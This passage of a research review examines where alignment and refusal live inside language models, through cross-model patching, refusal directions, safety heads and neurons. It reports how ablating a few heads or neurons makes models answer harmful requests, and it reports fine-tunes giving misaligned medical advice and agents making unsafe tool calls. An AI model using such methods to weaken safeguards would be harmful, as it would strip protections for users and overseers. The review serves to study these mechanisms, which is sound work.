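### The rank-4 reconstruction

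To test whether the effect was low-rank, Chaudhury collected the Instruct model's activations at one layer for every token of every example, and applied SVD. Keeping the four largest components gives:

H_approx = U₄ Σ₄ V₄ᵀ

Patching this approximation into the base model gave a mean effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. The results table labels the layer as 9, which may be layer 8 counted from one instead of zero. More seriously, the text gives the four components' share of the variance as about 15%, while the table gives it as 0.986.

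The higher figure would not be surprising and would have little to do with alignment. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe how a few tokens in a transformer acquire extremely large activations that stay nearly constant across layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the first token's state also points in almost the same direction whatever the input. Suppose the first token's activation has a length of 1,000 and each of 100 other tokens has a length of 10. The first token's squared length is 1,000,000 and the others' add up to 10,000, so the first token accounts for 99% of the sum. An SVD across all tokens could therefore reach 98.6% mainly by describing that one token.

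The SVD did not use the shift, so the base model may also have these components. Chaudhury did not check this by patching in four components of the base model's own activations.

The near-perfect score also casts doubt on what the margin measures. A rank-4 approximation describes each token with four numbers instead of 2,048, which should make it very hard for the remaining layers to determine which words were in the input. If the margin is still the same, it may not be measuring a preference between two particular answers.

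### What the Instruct model learned

Chaudhury's paper calls the tuned model "DPO" in a figure caption but describes supervised fine-tuning in its methods section. Both labels are incomplete, because according to NVIDIA's *Model Information* page for Llama 3.2, developers trained the model with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (training on the best of several sampled answers) and DPO. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of learning human preferences from those of learning to answer questions in a conversation.

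Despite these problems, the evidence shows that copying mid-layer activations from the Instruct model into the base model raised the relative probability of preferred answers in this pair of small models, and that partial copies had smaller effects. It does not establish that one layer is a bottleneck, that four directions account for the effect, or that preference training produced it.

### Crossing early and late layers

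Patching in both directions produces two hybrids, one with aligned early layers and one with aligned late layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) combines these with the two unaltered models in a four-cell design, with both models cut at the same boundary. U is the state that the early layers produce, L is the stack of late layers, B is the base model, and D is a descendant, a model trained further from that base.

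To choose what to measure, Zhou gives both models the same prompt and lets them write until they first choose different tokens. The descendant's choice is t⁺ and the base model's is t⁻. Up to that point the text is identical, so all four combinations process the same tokens. The score for each is:

Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's has one effect on the base model's state and another on the descendant's state:

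Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

The interaction is the difference between them:

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is zero, the late layers have the same effect whichever model supplies the state. If C is positive, they have a larger effect when their own model supplies it.

Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, placing the boundary between early and late layers about 60% of the way through. On average, the aligned model's late layers added 0.759 logits to the margin when they received the base model's state and 2.439 logits when they received the aligned model's state, a difference (the interaction) of 1.680 logits. The late layers therefore had only 31% as much effect on the base model's state as on their own model's. The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.253 logits in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.534 in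 Mistral-7B.

### Why a late effect need not be a late mechanism

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose early layers produce a signal, late layers multiply it by a weight, and the result is the margin. The base model has a signal of 1 and a weight of 1, and training raises the signal to 3 and the weight to 2:

| | Base late layers | Aligned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | 1 | 2 |
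| Aligned early layers | 3 | 6 |

Within the aligned model, swapping the late layers changes the margin by 3 points, from 3 to 6. When the late layers receive the base model's signal, the same swap changes the margin by only 1 point, so the other 2 points depend on what the early layers learned. A researcher who ran only the first comparison might attribute all 3 points to a mechanism in the late layers.

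Writing the interaction out in full shows a limit of the test:

C = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B)

C measures how much the effects of the early and late layers depend on each other. Its value stays the same if the two halves swap roles, so it cannot be used to attribute the shared part to either half. In the example, it would be just as accurate to say that 2 points of the early layers' effect depend on the late layers.

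The formula gives a very different pattern for Chaudhury's experiment. If both hybrids really had margins close to the Instruct model's, C would be negative, because either half alone would produce most of the effect. Chaudhury used whole answers and a smaller model, so the two results do not necessarily conflict, but checking this would require all four margins on the same examples.

### How robust the interaction is

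Zhou replaced the state at every token position and reran the late layers from there, using the same output matrix in all four combinations. Copying a model's own state back into it reproduced its logits exactly. Applying a rotation fitted to line up the two models' activations barely changed the interaction, which was 1.615 logits with the rotation and 1.609 without it, so a simple mismatch of coordinates is not the cause.

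The interaction was 1.80 logits with the boundary at half depth, 1.15 at 80% depth and 0.34 when only the final layer was swapped. It was positive in all five pairs at each of the seven boundaries tested, so none of these boundaries isolated a set of late layers in the aligned models that worked as well on the base model's state as on the aligned model's own.

The effect also extended to which token was most likely. The aligned model's late layers made its token the most likely one in 22.3% of cases when run on the base model's state and 51.3% when run on the aligned model's state.

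These figures describe the points where two models first disagree, not typical tokens. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. Zhou also used prompts without a chat template, which prevents the template from confounding the comparison but tests the aligned models outside their normal format. A quarter of the 600 prompts concerned safety, but the average covers all of them, so it does not show how large the interaction is for refusal.

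### Descendants of one base model

The interaction could simply be a cost of joining two different models. To examine this, Zhou measured it in seven released descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, with the same 1,400 prompts and the same boundary:

| Descendant | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | 1.57 |
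| Hermes-3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | 2.20 |

The most informative case is OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits to the margin when given the base model's state and 3.28 when given its own. The interaction was about −0.15, and its confidence interval included zero. Late layers can therefore have a large effect that is nearly the same size when the state comes from a model without that fine-tuning.

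Zhou also continued training the base model separately on code and on biomedical text. Both versions got better at predicting text in their domain, but their interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and 0.018. So joining two checkpoints does not automatically produce a positive interaction, although these training runs were much smaller than full instruction tuning. The biomedical model had a larger interaction, 0.283, on biomedical prompts, so the result also depends on what the prompts ask for.

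The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training process, and the interaction measured in them grows at each stage. Zhou advises against attributing the increases to particular stages, so they do not establish that preference training makes late layers more dependent on early ones. The comparison is also inexact because each stage first diverges from the base model at different tokens.

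### Identical answers with different requests

Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes a large interaction, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment. Zhou trained two LoRA fine-tunes on the same problems and answers, with the answers in plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. The prompts for one fine-tune requested the format with ordinary instructions, while those for the other used made-up codes such as "::DAX::", which had no meaning for the base model.

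Zhou trained three pairs on each of two base models. Both versions learned the task, producing the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The interaction was higher with made-up codes in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The same answers can therefore depend on different relationships between early and late layers.

Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already puts the base model into a state that the trained late layers can use. But the base model's early layers have learned nothing about "::DAX::", so for that string the late layers depend more on trained early layers.

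The change in the interaction is better supported than the value of the interaction itself. In Llama, the interaction was negative in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with made-up codes. The size of the change also depends on the comparison token. Zhou replaced the original comparison after finding that the two versions used the same alternative token in only 2 of 468 paired cases. When Zhou scored only the logit of the correct token, the average change in Qwen fell from 5.56 to 2.15, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The average change in Llama was 4.13, almost the same as before.

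Trained late layers might be able to start a refusal from the base model's signal of harm. But if they respond to a new activation direction, as Du and colleagues' results suggest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they would need the trained early layers to produce that direction.

Another 2026 study found no such dependence for a narrower computation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) crossed a supervised fine-tuned model with its final version on arithmetic problems that involve carrying a digit. It copied a short span of states from a matched problem with the opposite carry, and subtracted the effect of copying the same problem's states between checkpoints:

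Δ_carry = m(h from opposite carry) − m(h from same input)

Here m is the log-probability margin between the digit that the opposite carry would give and the correct digit. The subtraction removes any disruption caused by moving a state between models, so it is a useful addition to four-cell tests. The study found no clear sign that either model's late layers worked better with carries from its own early layers, but with only 15 problem pairs, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

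### Locating a change by token position

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) divide a model by token position, whereas cutting by depth treats all positions alike. When a model generates text, attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, for all the earlier tokens. Loos and Eberle copied this store, the KV cache, from a fine-tuned model into the original model, which then wrote its answer with its own weights. They also copied the cache in the other direction.

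Researchers fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on 12 tasks each. Habits such as answering in German or refusing every request generally transferred to the original model when it used the fine-tuned model's cache of the prompt, and mostly disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the original model's cache. Skills such as extracting records in JSON format mostly did not transfer. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on bad medical advice, 7.2% of its answers were misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout.

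Much of the effect came from a few positions, particularly tokens in the system prompt and chat template, including the last token before the answer. These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could store a learned behaviour at those positions regardless of what the user asked. Plotting the effect by layer, averaged across positions, would hide this concentration.

The result may not hold for ordinary alignment training, because refusing everything is simpler than refusing only harmful requests. The fine-tuned models also seemed to depend less on their caches when Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or trained all the weights.

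Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that the weights changed by post-training and the states that carry its effect can be in different places. The study asked models whether people or AI had written a set of German texts. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average, although probes could still separate the two kinds of text. In two models with a public checkpoint for each training stage, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. But from the middle of the network onwards, only the states at the tokens after the text, which contained the question and answer cue, could transfer the change.

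### Repairing a harmful fine-tune with 17 heads

In a 2026 forum post, a researcher used cross-model patching to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The researcher copied activations into it from the original Instruct model, which gave mostly safe advice.

The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLPs, or 1,008 components in total. The researcher ranked them by how much fine-tuning had changed their weights, tested the top 200 one at a time, and then combined the most promising. A component stayed in the set only if it moved the model towards safe answers on multiple-choice medical questions without lowering a science score too much. The final set had 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

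A language model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Instruct model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Copying 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Removing a single direction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for caution | 10 | 3 | 23 |

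Copying the heads almost restored the original model's performance, giving 27 safe answers and 1 unsafe one. The few-shot baseline, which only adds three safe example answers to the prompt, gave 23 safe answers and 9 unsafe ones. This result suggests that fine-tuning had left much of the ability to give safe advice intact, and that the right context could bring it out.

In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with similar training, a set of 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. This worked only after the researcher loosened the limit, originally set for Qwen, on how much the science score could change.

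Training probably made the harmful change outside the 17 heads. The researcher describes the fine-tune as altering MLP weights, yet the search selected no MLP slices. Across components, the amount of weight change correlated slightly negatively with the effect on behaviour (rank correlation −0.17). The heads may only relay signals from altered components elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues warn can happen in cross-model patching.

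The selected heads were also not specific to medicine. On the multiple-choice questions, they raised the medical margin by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But they raised the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random components, so part of the medical gain may come from a general shift towards correct answers.

In a further test, the multiple-choice margin overstated the change in the model's behaviour. The researcher took the average difference between the harmful and original models' activations and added that direction to the original model. The margin fell from 25.1 to −0.2, but 9 of 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 after adding a random direction. The post argues from this that harmful behaviour is easier to remove than to install. The direct test would be to copy the harmful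 model's 17 heads into the original model, which the researcher did not try.

Removing a single direction worked much better in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, where it cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to about 1% in another model trained on bad medical advice. That study measured general misalignment, while the forum experiment rated medical answers. One direction might control how far the bad behaviour spreads to other subjects even if it does not control the medical advice itself.

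Both experiments used models fine-tuned on narrow data, and the effects of that training may be easier to localise than those of ordinary alignment training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models, including several trained on bad medical advice. Activation differences on the first few tokens of unrelated text often revealed what a model had been trained on. The paper attributes this to overfitting on examples with a shared theme, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect. It warns that such models may be unrealistic substitutes for chat-tuned ones. The successful 17-head repair therefore gives little indication of how many heads a comparable patch from an aligned model into its base would need.

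## Patching inside one aligned model: layers, heads and neurons for refusal

Patching inside one aligned model means copying activations between a harmful and a harmless prompt. It tests what the model uses to refuse, including anything it learned before alignment, whereas patching between a base model and its aligned version tests what training changed. Researchers have patched layers, attention heads and single neurons within one model, and have reached quite different conclusions about how concentrated refusal is.

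### Three ways to train refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They used three methods on each:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers
- SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe
- odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which favours preferred answers over rejected ones, as DPO does, but needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

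The two SFT methods used the same 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them from a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts built from the safety dataset. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore come partly from the data.

Nguyen and colleagues took 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and copied the residual stream from the harmless run into the harmful run, one layer at a time. They calculated recovery from the logit of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token. This form of patching, called noising, tests whether the harmful prompt's state is necessary for refusal.

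The effect peaked in late layers in all nine trained models. In the SFT and ORPO versions of Llama, it was lowest at layer 12 of 32 and rose gradually from there. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that early layers recognise harmful content and that layers from about 16 onwards carry out the refusal.

### Late peaks and middle peaks

The late peak can result from the experimental design alone, because patching the whole state near the end of the network brings recovery close to 1 regardless of which layers determine refusal.

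The early part of the curve is also ambiguous. Eight of the nine models had a positive effect at the first layer, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the base models had already learned concepts of harm. But a patch this early can also amount to swapping the prompt's words, because the model has barely processed them, and that would change the answer of any model that responds to its prompt.

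Most reports of earlier peaks are based on a different measurement. Nguyen and colleagues themselves measured the length of the unnormalised refusal direction relative to the average length of activations at the same layer. After SFT and ORPO, this relative length peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen. They call these middle layers, though the layers are about 60% to 85% of the way through the network.

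In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that projections onto the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones most widely at layers 11 and 17. Removing the layer-11 direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%. Yet their component analysis of the same model pointed to late attention heads. These findings are compatible if a signal available in the middle layers affects the output through later heads.

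The design does not explain every middle-layer peak. Chaudhury also replaced a layer's hidden states, though between two models, and found no effect in late layers, which remains unexplained.

A steering test by Nguyen and colleagues shows why the highest patching score is a poor guide to where refusal can be changed. They added the refusal direction either at five layers where it was relatively large or at the five layers with the highest patching scores:

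| Model | Where they added the direction | Successful jailbreaks before | Successful jailbreaks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | Relatively large direction | 36.0% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | Highest patching scores | 38.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, SFT | Relatively large direction | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, SFT | Highest patching scores | 31.2% | 29.6% |

The Qwen rows use half the maximum strength, which hardly changed accuracy on a knowledge test. At full strength, adding the direction in the layers where it was relatively large cut the jailbreak success rate to 5.6%, but knowledge accuracy fell from 59% to 30%. In both models, the layers with the highest patching scores were the worse place to strengthen refusal, as expected if the answer is largely determined by those layers.

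### Components near the end of the network

Nguyen and colleagues next patched individual components in only the five layers with the highest scores. They tested each layer's MLP and the five attention heads ranked highest by attribution patching. These layers are near the end of the network, so the search could not have found any heads in the early or middle layers.

In the table, a positive effect means that replacing the component's output with its value from the harmless prompt weakened refusal. A negative effect means the component had been suppressing refusal.

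| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | The layer-31 MLP dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | All tested components support refusal | MLPs act in opposite directions (−0.44 and +0.25) | All tested components support refusal |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in the top layers support refusal | The layer-31 MLP works against refusal (−0.36) | MLPs dominate, led by layer 32 (+0.48) |

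The training method clearly made a difference, but the reasoning versions are hard to compare with the others. The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before answering, whereas the other versions can refuse at once. This delay may account for some of the difference between components.

In the SFT and ORPO versions of Gemma, the effects ranged from +0.24 to +0.47, meaning each replacement removed about a quarter to a half of the margin. This looks more like a process that needs many components at once than the redundant encoding Nguyen and colleagues describe. If several components could each sustain refusal alone, replacing one of them would do little.

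The rankings of components in these two versions were also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new rankings correlated with the originals at an average of 0.45 and 0.39, compared with 0.93 for Gemma's reasoning version. Two runs of the same ORPO model differed on whether it had refused 18 of the 256 harmless prompts.

### Four steps to a gate head

Frank searched for individual heads that help turn the detection of a sensitive subject into refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the search used 24 matched pairs of politically sensitive and control prompts, and later tests used 120. It had four steps:

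1. **Output attribution** measures how much each head directly raises the logits of refusal tokens relative to an ordinary answer.
2. **Directional intervention** changes one head's activation along a direction that separates sensitive from control prompts, and measures the effect on the output.
3. **Activation interchange** swaps one head's activations between the two prompts in a pair, in both directions.
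4. **Knockout** sets one head's output to zero and repeats the output attribution for later heads.

The first step uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If x is what a head adds at the last prompt token, its attribution is approximately:

attribution = x · (average output vector of refusal tokens − output vector of the answer token)

Frank adjusted x for the model's final normalisation and subtracted the control prompt's attribution from the sensitive prompt's. The highest-ranked of Qwen's 1,152 heads was in layer 35, close to the output.

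The second step was stronger than an ordinary ablation because Frank subtracted five times the activation's component along the chosen direction, so a component of 1 became −4. The score was the average negative log-likelihood per token of a short continuation that the model had written for the control prompt. A lower score after the sensitive prompt means the model has become more likely to answer as it did for the control. Head 7 in layer 22 (L22.H7) had the largest effect, closing 8.8% of the gap between the two prompts. L17.H17 came sixth with 1.8%.

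The third step tested the ten heads that ranked highest in the second. If ℓ is the same negative log-likelihood, the two scores are:

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's control activations)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(control, with the head's sensitive activations) − ℓ(control)] / G

Here G is the original gap, ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control). Necessity and sufficiency are measured by noising and denoising a single head. L17.H17 had the strongest combined result, with a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%, so Frank calls it the gate. Frank calls the later heads amplifiers.

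### Why output attribution misses the gate

L17.H17 accounted for less than 1% of the output attribution. It ranked 149th among Qwen's heads on the 24 pairs and 292nd on the 120 pairs. A search based only on direct contributions to the output would have discarded it.

A head can affect refusal even when its output attribution is zero. Suppose the first number in the residual stream raises the refusal logit and the second has no direct effect on it. A gate head adds (0, 2). A later head multiplies the second number by 3 and adds the result to the first, contributing (6, 0). Output attribution credits the later head with all 6 points and the gate head with none, but removing the gate head reduces the later head's contribution to zero.

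Qwen partly fits this pattern. L17.H17 made the second-largest contribution of any head up to layer 17 along a direction separating sensitive from control prompts, so it writes a strong signal. But each amplifier Frank tested also contributed less than 1% at the output, where other components supplied most of the signal. MLPs accounted for about 23% of the direct attribution on the 120 pairs and about 61% on prompts about a single topic.

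The knockout tested whether later heads depend on the gate, L17.H17. Setting the gate to zero reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads and raised that of the sixth. The confidence intervals for the five reductions all excluded zero, two of them only narrowly. On a separate set of 20 pairs, removing the gate reduced later contributions by 10.5% on average. Removing any one of ten random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. The later heads therefore depend on the gate more than on an arbitrary head, but only partially.

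### How much a necessity of 1% shows

The interchange result is unlikely to be chance. Frank multiplied the two scores and compared the product with 10,000 versions in which the signs of the measurements were randomly flipped, and none matched it. But the effect is small. Removing the gate's information closes about 1.15% of the gap, and adding it to the control run reproduces about 0.35%. Frank also tested only ten heads this way, so a stronger gate could exist among the other 1,142.

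The score also may not measure refusal. It depends on the likelihood of the control prompt's answer, which may include details that fit only that prompt. A head that carries the subject of the prompt could change this likelihood without affecting the decision to refuse. L17.H17 concentrates its attention on the politically sensitive word, as such a head would.

Qwen also refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts in Frank's larger set, and Tiananmen was the only topic it refused consistently. An average over that set mostly reflects prompts the model didn't refuse. Repeating the interchange on refused prompts and measuring refusal would show whether the head gates refusal or political content more generally.

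### Phi, Gemma and the refusals that stayed

Frank ran the same four steps on Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B:

| Model | Gate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads suppressed by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

All three gates lie about 40% to 50% of the way through their networks. In Phi and Gemma, but not in Qwen, the same head also had the largest effect in the directional intervention. Across the three models, the knockout suppressed 10 of 14 later heads, strengthened three and had an unclear effect on one.

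Frank then checked whether these heads controlled the refusals that Phi actually wrote. People labelled 33 answers to harmful prompts for each intervention without knowing which one had produced them:

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
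| An earlier set of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Altering the gate had almost no effect, and altering a group within one layer had an effect indistinguishable from chance. In Gemma, intervening on all the identified bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, according to an automated check. The ten-head result in Phi is much stronger evidence of a causal role in refusal, but it suggests that control is spread across layers. A comparison with ten random heads from the same layers would show how specific the effect is to the chosen heads.

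An internal score also failed to predict which prompts Phi would refuse. The score was the change in the activations' projection onto a direction separating sensitive from control prompts. Over 96 labelled answers, its correlation with refusal was 0.43, but this fell to −0.09, with a wide confidence interval, after Frank removed the average differences between interventions.

In a conference abstract of this work, Frank claims more than the full paper supports, calling the gate "causally necessary" and reporting the same pattern in twelve models. Frank ran only the screening steps on nine of the twelve, without the knockout, and writes in the full paper that these screens do not establish a shared mechanism. In Llama-3.3-70B, one screen picked a head in layer 77 and another picked one in layer 26, so the apparent location depended on the screening method.

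### Safety heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already reported a far larger effect from a single head in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They altered each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat separately. Altering the most important head for a given query changed about 0.006% of the model's parameters and raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, which comes from the same base model, the share rose from 27% to 55%. Altering three heads in Llama, or 0.018% of its parameters, raised the share to 72%. With more than three heads altered, the model increasingly produced nonsense.

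The result depends heavily on what it means to ablate a head. One method made the head attend equally to every available token, so it still wrote something, but no longer selected any part of the prompt. The other kept its attention pattern and shrank its output almost to zero. For heads chosen over a whole dataset, the average increase in harmful answers was:

| Prompt set | Equal attention | Output shrunk |
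|---|---|---|
| Malicious Instruct | 68 points | 2 points |
| JailbreakBench | 63 points | 0 points |

The two methods also picked almost entirely different heads. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads extract safety information from the prompt, and that redundancy may hide the effect of shrinking their outputs. A head with equal attention may instead disrupt refusal by writing an unusual mixture of the whole prompt into the residual stream. In that case, the result would not show that refusal normally depends on the head. Substituting the head's usual output on harmless prompts would be a better test.

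In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the single most important head was in layer 2, far earlier than Frank's gates or the late components in Nguyen and colleagues' study. Changing this head affects the computation in every later layer, so its importance does not show that the refusal decision is made in layer 2. The important heads in Llama and Vicuna also overlapped substantially, which suggests they developed mostly before alignment training.

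### Safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B first on conversations and then, with DPO, on preferences for harmless answers. They ranked each model's neurons, the individual numbers inside its MLPs, by how much DPO changed their activations while the model was writing an answer.

They then used a form of cross-model patching, copying the activations of the highest-ranked neurons from the DPO model into the earlier model. Because a harmful answer can unfold over many tokens, they repeated the copy for every token. At each step, both models processed the text so far, and the earlier model used the copied activations to generate the next token, which was added to the text.

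Chen and colleagues report that copying about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, was enough to reach over 90% of the DPO model's safety performance. Median recovery, which also accounts for how safe the earlier model already was, was lower, at 81%. Recovery ranged from 67% to 104% across three models and four test sets, calculated from their published scores. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect.

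The experiment provides limited evidence about location for two reasons. The training method could only rescale activations inside the MLPs, so safety training could not change the attention heads' weights. The random neurons were also a weak baseline, since DPO had probably changed most of them very little. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most important for safety overlapped substantially with those most important for helpfulness, although the two kinds of training set them to different values. Preference training in general may therefore use these neurons.

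### Control neurons and the search for backups

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter tests for single neurons in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and had 2 to 32 billion parameters. A probe first narrowed about a million candidates to around 2,000 per model. The probe compared harmful prompts that the model refused with safe prompts that it answered, so the labels reflected the model's behaviour as well as the prompt's content.

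The researchers then replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average on safe prompts and measured the fall in the probability of words that open a refusal. Altering any neuron may change this probability slightly, so they repeated the test on 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, drawn from similar layers. If d is a neuron's average effect, its score was:

Z = (d − average effect of the controls) / standard deviation of the controls' effects

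They accepted a neuron only if its effect was significantly larger than the controls' after a correction for testing many neurons.

Other components can compensate for a lost one, which is called self-repair, so they fixed the accepted neurons at their safe averages and repeated the whole search twice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds yielded 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round yielded only 38% to 78% of the final set.

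The neurons found in later rounds may not be backups, however. Each round tested only a limited number of the highest-ranked candidates, so a later neuron could have been active all along but tested only after accepted neurons were removed from the list. Measuring the same neuron's effect before and after silencing the first set would show whether that effect had grown.

The final sets contained 48 to 130 neurons, about 0.01% of each model's total, and were concentrated in the MLPs of middle layers. Fixing these neurons at their safe averages reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on prompts like those in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different set of prompts. In some models, the neurons mainly affected standard refusal phrases rather than the decision to refuse. The selection method favours such neurons because it scores neurons by the first word of the refusal.

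The same search on harmful images paired with a neutral question found at most nine neurons per model, and their effects did not carry over reliably to other images. In Gemma-4-31B, no neuron passed the test, although the model refused more than 90% of the image prompts by a keyword count. Finding a small set of neurons for refusing text therefore does not imply that a similarly small set exists for other inputs.

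The sparsity figures are less contradictory than they look, because the studies set their components different tasks:

| Study | Components | What the intervention had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 to 3 heads | Disrupt refusal |
| Chen and colleagues | About 20,000 neurons | Restore safe answers in a less safe model |
| Li and colleagues | 48 to 130 neurons | Weaken refusal |

If refusal needs a thousand neurons to work together, disabling a few might stop it, but restoring it would take the whole thousand. Stopping refusal by disabling a small set of neurons is therefore only weak evidence that a small set computes it.

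### Refusing in text and refusing to act

All these experiments measure what models write, but agents can also cause harm by calling tools, for example to transfer money or open a patient's record. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal direction found in text also governs those actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and presented each request in three settings, as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data.

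The researchers computed a direction from harmful and harmless chat prompts. In four of the five models, activations projected less strongly onto this direction when tools were available, and in all five a weaker projection predicted unsafe tool calls. They then set the projection at one layer to its value in the matching chat prompt. This is the single-direction patch described earlier, with the chat prompt as the source and the tool prompt as the target.

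| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call with tools | Chat refusals before and after removing the direction | Unsafe calls prevented by the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 78% → 94% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 49% → 33% | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 68% → 33% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 66% → 100% | 90% |
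| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 71% → 59% | 13% |

The patch prevented only a minority of unsafe calls except in Gemma, where few calls were unsafe to begin with. It mostly worked by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than how safely it does so.

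The test is less informative because the direction did not clearly control refusal in text. Removing it increased chat refusals in Qwen and Gemma, the opposite of the effect that removing a refusal direction should have. In a control experiment on Llama, removing the direction reduced refusals from 69% to 62%, but removing the direction of the average activation reduced them to 34%. Only Command-R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check that removing a direction leaves answers to harmless prompts largely unchanged.

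The choice of layer may be partly responsible. Gupta and colleagues picked the layer where the difference vector between harmful and harmless activations was longest. Activations tend to grow with depth, so Nguyen and colleagues divided by the average activation length before comparing layers. Without that correction, the chosen layers all fell 81% to 84% of the way through the network, close to the latest the search allowed. A direction from an earlier layer might control both refusals and tool calls better.

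The tool versions of the prompts explicitly asked for particular tools, so the change in behaviour may be partly due to the wording and not just the availability of tools. The results still show that a high refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to an agent's actions. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls on a share of its refused requests more than twice as large as Llama's.

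### Open-weight and production models

All the studies in this section used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Patching requires access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on production models available only through a chat window or an API.

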